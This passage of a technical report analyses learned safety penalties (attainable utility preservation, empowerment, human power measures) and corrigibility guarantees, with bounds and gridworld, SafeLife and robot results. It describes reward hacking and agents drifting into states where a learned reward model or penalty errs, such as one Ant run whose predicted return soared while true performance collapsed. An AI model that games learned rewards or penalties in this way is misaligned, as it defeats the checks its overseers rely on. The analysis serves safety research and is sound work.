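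Their method filters the agent's experience. The agent first learns a reward model and a Q-function from data without any hacking. In the gridworlds this data comes from a safe version of the level, and in the robot tasks from random actions. When a new experience brings a reward that the model didn't predict, the algorithm does the following:

1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
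2. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with the current reward model and Q-function, which stay fixed during the scoring.
3. It keeps the experience only if the first copy scores at least as well as the second.

With ten random seeds per task, the ordinary learners hacked the reward in the gridworlds and robot tasks. The filtered agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In Tomato Watering, where stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the filter needed a model of the world that the bucket doesn't affect.

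The learned evaluator is frozen only while it scores the two copies, and between checks it keeps learning from the experiences the filter has accepted. In a separate experiment that is closer to the frozen AUP table, Opryshko and colleagues removed the filter, froze the reward model after the initial training, and trained the agent to optimise its reward. This agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

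In Absent Supervisor, performance fell sharply, and nine of the ten seeds did worse than the worst seed trained on the true reward. The paper describes this as reward hacking, but the observed return was also low, so the agent wasn't gaining from the flaw in the observed reward. It was more likely following errors in the reward model, which had not been trained on the level without a supervisor. Performance was also poor in Tomato Watering, but the comparison there is unfair because the frozen agent had no world model to protect it from the bucket.

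The clearest sign of selection comes from a single run with the simulated Ant robot. The predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. A reward model that overestimated reward everywhere could explain the high prediction, but it wouldn't by itself explain the change in behaviour. The agent seems to have moved to states where the model's errors were large. This happened in one run of ten, which is weak evidence about frequency (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 45%). Nothing in the run suggests that the agent could tell the model's errors from genuine rewards, so the run isn't evidence that it actively pursued those errors.

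Such a filter could make matters worse for the AUP agent in the door example. Suppose the filter checked every new experience, and the agent had just learned that the broken-door state is worth less than its table value. The copy trained with this experience would take the detour, and the copy trained without it would take the shortcut. The current table still contains the mistake and scores the detour at 0.90 and the shortcut at 0.963, so the filter would reject the experience that corrects the error. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a badly calibrated initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences. Their filter protects a good evaluator from misleading rewards, but the AUP agent here has a bad evaluator and needs the new data.

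### Why a low average error is not enough

The guarantees for the filter depend on the evaluator's largest error, not its average one. If the evaluator's estimate of a policy's return is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the filter rejects any experience that would reduce the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. Opryshko and colleagues bound $\epsilon$ by

$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n\,\epsilon_Q$$

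where $n$ is the number of steps in each test run, $\epsilon_R$ is the reward model's largest error and $\epsilon_Q$ is the Q-function's. In most of their gridworlds $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, so the bound is $15.7\,\epsilon_R + 0.21\,\epsilon_Q$. If the reward model is wrong by at most 0.05 and the Q-function by at most 1, $\epsilon$ can be as large as 1.0, and the guarantee covers only losses above 2.0. In practice the filter may do better, because the two copies' scores share many of the same errors.

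The worst case matters because an agent can spend all its time on actions that are rare in the training data. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of the data that covers each action in each state. The errors on a policy's path then satisfy

$$\sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\,|g(s,a)| \;\le\; \max_{s,a}\frac{\eta^\pi(s,a)}{d(s,a)}\;\times\;\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,|g(s,a)|$$

where $g$ is the penalty gap. The last sum is the average error on the data, and the ratio in front of it can be enormous.

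In the door example, the agent breaks the door once the learned penalty for the shortcut is more than 0.85 too low. Suppose every other penalty is exact. The average error that is enough to mislead the agent then depends on how often the shortcut appears in the data:

| Shortcut's share of the data | Average error at which the agent breaks the door |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.085 |
| 1% | 0.0085 |
| 0.1% | 0.00085 |

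The agent's loss under the exact penalty is 0.57 in every row. The table illustrates how low the average error may have to be before the guarantee that Fluri and colleagues proved for learned rewards is useful. Their theory shows that optimisation can turn a small average error into a large loss, which is what this report calls selection of errors. It doesn't involve an agent that recognises errors, so it has no bearing on active pursuit.

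For an AUP agent, reporting the average error on the training data is therefore of little use without also reporting how well those data cover the actions the agent ends up taking. Collecting more data of the same kind makes the average more precise but does not change that coverage. The same effort would be more useful if it went into sampling the actions on the optimised policy's path, retraining, and optimising again.

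### Learned empowerment

Empowerment, another formal measure of power, measures how much an agent's actions determine its future states, without using a reward function. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) compared a learned estimate of empowerment with a direct calculation in small environments.

They use a version called effective empowerment. From state $s_t$, the agent takes action $a_t$ according to its policy, and $s_*$ is a state it reaches a random number of steps later. The empowerment of $s_t$ is the mutual information

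$$I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}\right]$$

which measures how much knowing the action helps to predict the later state. If an agent chooses equally among three permanent exits, its action tells us which of three places it will end up in. Ignoring the time before it leaves, that is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. With two exits it is 1 bit, and if every action leads to the same place it is zero.

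Effective empowerment depends on what the agent does, not on the best it could do. Suppose the agent unlocks a third exit but keeps choosing only between the first two. Its effective empowerment stays at 1 bit, even though its attainable utility has risen for every auxiliary reward that favours the third exit. Even a perfect estimate of effective empowerment would therefore miss a gain in power that exact AUP would penalise.

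Song and colleagues tested their estimator on language models that played text versions of two games. One was a 5 × 5 gridworld with three layouts, in which boxes trapped the agent, left it a way out, or could be pushed. The other was the Tower of Hanoi with four disks, which has 81 configurations. A neural network learned to predict later states from written descriptions, once with the agent's action and once without it, and the difference between the two scores gave the estimate. The estimates agreed well with the direct calculation (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

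A high rank correlation shows that the estimator puts states in roughly the right order, but not that its values are accurate. An estimator that gave every state half its true empowerment would still have a rank correlation of 1. AUP depends on the sizes of differences as well as their order. With finite training data, the network's scores can also contain a leftover bias that depends on the action, and this bias wouldn't cancel when an action is compared with the no-op.

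The direct calculation is a reliable reference only when the researcher knows which descriptions refer to the same state, as is normally the case in a gridworld. When Song and colleagues varied the wording of the game descriptions, the direct calculation treated each new wording as a new state, and its errors became much larger than the learned estimator's.

The experiment gives no evidence of selection or active pursuit, because it did not reward or penalise the language models for their estimated empowerment in the games. A follow-up could train an agent to keep the estimate low, then repeat the direct calculation on its new path. If the estimate fell much further than the directly calculated value, the agent would have found errors in the estimator rather than given up influence.

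## How far do results from small environments carry?

The algebra of the penalty gap doesn't depend on the size of the environment. The inequality between the two agents' trajectory gaps and the bound on the loss would also hold in a world with billions of states and a neural network in place of the table. Both results require frozen penalties and well-optimised policies, and it is hard to optimise policies well in a large world.

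The size, location and sign of the errors depend on the learner, its data and how it represents states, so they must be measured again in each new setting. For instance, the proof that a table starting at zero never overestimates no longer holds once outcomes are random or a network replaces the table.

### SafeLife, where no exact value exists

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of large random levels based on the Game of Life. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and it might destroy fragile green patterns in the process. It sees only a 25 × 25 window around itself.

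A random reward for every possible screen would have been far too hard to learn, so they built a single auxiliary reward in three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) learned to reduce each screen to one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
2. A Q-network learned the values of this reward for one million steps.
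3. They froze the Q-network and trained a new agent on the penalised reward for 3.9 million steps, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The agent was judged by a side-effect score, which compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. The table compares the penalised agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

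| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

The penalty clearly improved the agent's behaviour, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. The results also varied with the levels the program generated.

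The side-effect score is a poor measure of the penalty's accuracy. A much cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP on two of the four tasks, although it used no learned values. An AUP agent could also have large penalty gaps that never affect a green cell.

One reviewer of Turner and colleagues' NeurIPS submission asked whether longer training might make the agent "overfit" the single auxiliary reward and cause more side effects. This is close to asking whether the agent seeks out underestimates. The agent had almost four times as many steps to optimise against the frozen network as the network had to learn its values. The longest runs lasted six million steps in total, so the concern remains open. A longer run in which the learned penalty kept falling while side effects rose would support the concern.

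The same reviewer wondered whether the learned penalty could measure how well the agent avoided side effects. It would be a biased measure, because the agent has optimised its behaviour to keep the penalty low.

In the runs that compressed each screen to 4, 16 or 64 numbers, side effects usually increased with the number of dimensions. Turner and colleagues suggested that the richer rewards were harder to learn and had left the Q-network inaccurate. Another reviewer objected that the effect of a richer reward then can't be separated from the effect of a worse approximation. Exact-penalty agents in a small world could separate them. If those agents did equally well with 1 and 16 dimensions, the extra side effects would have to come from learning.

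The 2019 gridworld finding that more auxiliary rewards meant fewer side effects didn't carry over to SafeLife. The crate level in the gridworlds needed about five rewards, but SafeLife agents did well with one and poorly with four or eight, which surprised Turner and colleagues. Their description suggests that the extra rewards may have been duplicates, which would explain part of this result. When the code has one dimension, the auxiliary reward is the encoder's output, so unless they trained several encoders, the four or eight rewards were all the same function, perhaps rescaled. The exact penalty would then have had the same shape in every run. Averaging several networks for one reward should make the penalty steadier, so value errors don't obviously explain the poor results either. With three sets of levels and five seeds for each, chance may have contributed.

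The SafeLife penalty also uses a different formula, which averages the differences in attainable utility without dividing by SCALE. A uniform overestimate therefore cancels out, whereas in the gridworlds it would have made every scaled penalty too low. The two experiments could have penalty gaps of different signs even with identical value errors.

### Three objections to small worlds

**Networks generalise between states, unlike tables, which store each state separately.** Generalising can spread mistakes as well as knowledge. Researchers can check for such mistakes by training networks in worlds small enough to solve exactly, as Krakovna and colleagues did for future tasks and Song and colleagues did for empowerment. Song and colleagues then used their estimator on web browsing and tool use, where they had no exact values to compare it with. Estimated empowerment rose with task performance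 there, which makes the estimates useful but doesn't establish their accuracy.

A network can also memorise a small world. If it was trained on all 870 arrangements of the one-crate board, its errors on that board are a poor guide to its errors on unfamiliar layouts. The experimenter should generate many layouts, train on some of them and measure the penalty gaps on the rest. Exact values for a hundred layouts would take about five minutes to compute, at about three seconds per layout for thirty auxiliary rewards.

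An agent in a small environment has few options, so it has few chances to find a penalty that is far too low. Experiments can vary the number of actions and states and report the trend, but whether the trend can be extrapolated depends on the kind of error. The table compares two cases in which all options are equally good. In the first, every penalty has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the second, each penalty has a 0.1% chance of being 0.5 too low and is otherwise exact.

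| Options | Average gap of the chosen option, small common errors | Average gap of the chosen option, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.08 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.24 | −0.50 |

The rare errors seem negligible with ten options, but with a thousand they do twice as much damage as the common ones. A researcher who measured only the chosen action in small worlds would probably miss them. Recording the error of every entry and pooling the results across worlds would be better, since a hundred worlds with ten options each have a 63% chance of containing at least one rare error.

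A fixed training budget also gives each table entry fewer updates as the board grows. On the one-crate board, the 2019 budget allowed at most about 28 updates per entry. With two crates, it allows about two, so the errors would grow even if board size itself made no difference. The experimenter should vary board size and updates per entry separately.

**Exact values are exact only for the modelled world and the chosen auxiliary rewards.** Suppose the door example is modelled wrongly, so that a broken door repairs itself. The solver correctly calculates that, in this model, the agent can still reach X after the shortcut. Attainable utility therefore stays at 8.1 and the penalty is zero, although the true penalty is 1.

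Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, warn that faults in training could give robots that plan to increase human power "convenient" but inaccurate world models, leading to wishful thinking. When the model is wrong, the total penalty gap is the sum of two parts: the learned penalty minus the model's exact penalty, and the model's exact penalty minus the true one. An experimenter who builds a small world can measure both parts by deliberately giving the agent a wrong model. Outside such a world, the second part is usually unknown.

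The choice of auxiliary rewards similarly limits the results. Even an exactly computed penalty for thirty random rewards may miss the one ability that people care about, and using a larger solver won't help detect this.

### Substitutes for exact values

In a large environment, a researcher can start from a state on the penalised agent's path, train a new policy for the auxiliary goal and average its returns over fresh episodes. No policy's expected return can exceed the attainable utility, so this average is a lower bound in expectation. Sampling noise can still push a particular average above the true value. Training ten policies and reporting the best score from the episodes used to choose among them can also produce an overestimate, which is another case of the optimizer's curse.

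The bound still holds when episodes are cut short, as long as rewards are never negative. At SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, stopping after 200 steps reduces the discounted return by at most 0.08 out of a possible 33.

If the new policy reliably earns more than the Q-network predicted, the network's value was too low. This test could reveal the unexplored third exit, because a policy that starts training in the hall has a good chance of finding it. It is harder to prove that a value is too high. In the door example, the learner values the broken-door state at 8.5, and a new policy would earn nothing there. This suggests an overestimate, but a badly trained policy would also earn nothing.

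A penalty needs more than lower bounds, because it is a difference between two values. Suppose that the researcher has a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ for the value of the action and for that of the no-op. Then the unscaled penalty satisfies

$$\big|Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\varnothing)\big| \;\ge\; \max\big(L_a - U_\varnothing,\; L_\varnothing - U_a,\; 0\big)$$

We can get an upper bound by solving an easier version of the world, such as one with some walls removed. Every original policy must still be available there and earn at least as much, so the best return can't be lower than in the original. In the door example, a trained policy might show that waiting leaves an attainable return of at least 8.0. If we only have the general upper bound of 9 for the shortcut, we can't conclude anything about the penalty. A proof that no policy can get past the broken door would lower that bound to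 zero and show that the penalty is at least 8.0.

Another check comes from a proposition in the SafeLife paper. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues prove that their optimal values differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.97$, the penalty can be at most 1 if the states after the action and after the no-op are one step apart, and at most 8.8 if they are ten steps apart. If a network gives a penalty of 12 for states ten steps apart, the penalty is certainly too high. This check can't catch penalties that are too low, and it rarely applies when cells appear at random.

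*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) has the closest recent method for empowerment. It trains a policy to have as much influence over future states as possible, and uses that policy's influence as an estimate of the maximum. The estimate could never be too high if it used exact probabilities, but the method uses a learned model of future states instead, so the estimate can be too high or too low. The formula also limits a policy with $K$ distinct skills to a score of at most $\log K$, so with eight skills, a room with twenty exits might score no higher than one with ten.

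Second networks and ensembles are easier to train than new policies but, like second tables, they may share the first one's mistakes.

### Power measures with an exact and a learned version

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power comes in both forms. It adds up how well a person could achieve each of many possible goals:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V(s,g)^{2}$$

Here $V(s,g)$ is the probability that the person reaches goal $g$, allowing for human error and social norms. Someone who can choose freely among eight certain outcomes has 3 bits of power. In small games that never return to an earlier state, working backwards from the end gives the exact measure. A learning algorithm is available for larger worlds.

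In a gridworld test of a tabular version of the algorithm, a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is good evidence about behaviour, but as in SafeLife, the test didn't compare the learned power values with exact ones.

A learned value might have no single exact value to be compared with. Attainable utility has one because each sweep of value iteration shrinks the error. Heitzig and Potham's model of an imperfect human doesn't guarantee this, and they give a two-state example with several solutions. A person can stay and earn 1 per step at $\gamma = 0.99$, or leave and earn nothing, so the attainable utility of the first state is 100. In their model, though, the person picks the better action only with a certain probability. Solving the printed equations with the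 rationality parameter at 0.275 gives three self-consistent values for the first state, about 2.6, 5.4 and 100. (The corresponding choice probabilities are 0.73, 0.85 and nearly 1, whereas the supplement lists 0.52, 0.59 and 0.72.) A learner could settle on one of these values and a solver on another without either being wrong.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also computes its power measures by working backwards, and leaves estimating them in large worlds to a planned follow-up paper. Once that paper's estimation method is available, the small games would be a natural place to measure its errors.

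### Corrigibility guarantees

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Some formal work on corrigibility doesn't account for learning error. For example, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to turn an ordinary goal into one that an agent pursues without resisting updates, but its main theorem concerns optimal policies.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* allows for error. Its agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, with deference to people weighted most heavily, the AUP term fourth and the task last. According to the abstract, each term may be learned to a given mean-squared error. But the theorems require the learned weighted sum to be within $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ of the true one for every possible history, including those the agent never encounters, which is a much stronger condition. If a learned term is wrong by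 1 on one history in ten thousand and exact elsewhere, its mean-squared error is only 0.0001, but its largest error is 1.

For a single decision, the result is usable. Let $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ be the safety margins that the weights create, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the agent's shortfall from optimal planning. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or incurs any AUP penalty at all is at most

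$$\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big)\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)$$

With margins of 1, perfect planning and a model error of 0.01, that is 12%.

Over $T$ rounds, the bound is much weaker. Each margin must exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per round, so that future rewards can't outweigh a safety violation now. The paper says that suitable weights exist for $\gamma$ below 1/3 in the best case. The true limit seems to be lower. The third margin is at most the AUP weight $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$ because the other three safety weights are larger. The condition therefore implies

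$$\alpha_4 > \frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}$$

and the other margins lower the limit to 1/11. By comparison, the gridworld agents used 0.996.

A low discount factor also loosens the bound, which contains the factor $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}$. At $\gamma = 0.05$ and ten rounds, this is about $5 \times 10^{11}$, so the guarantee is vacuous unless the errors are extremely small. For higher discount factors, the paper suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping every round at the same level $c$ can't work once $\gamma$ reaches 1/2. With this clipping, no margin can exceed $2c$, and the condition requires a margin greater than $2c\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $2c$ for such $\gamma$.
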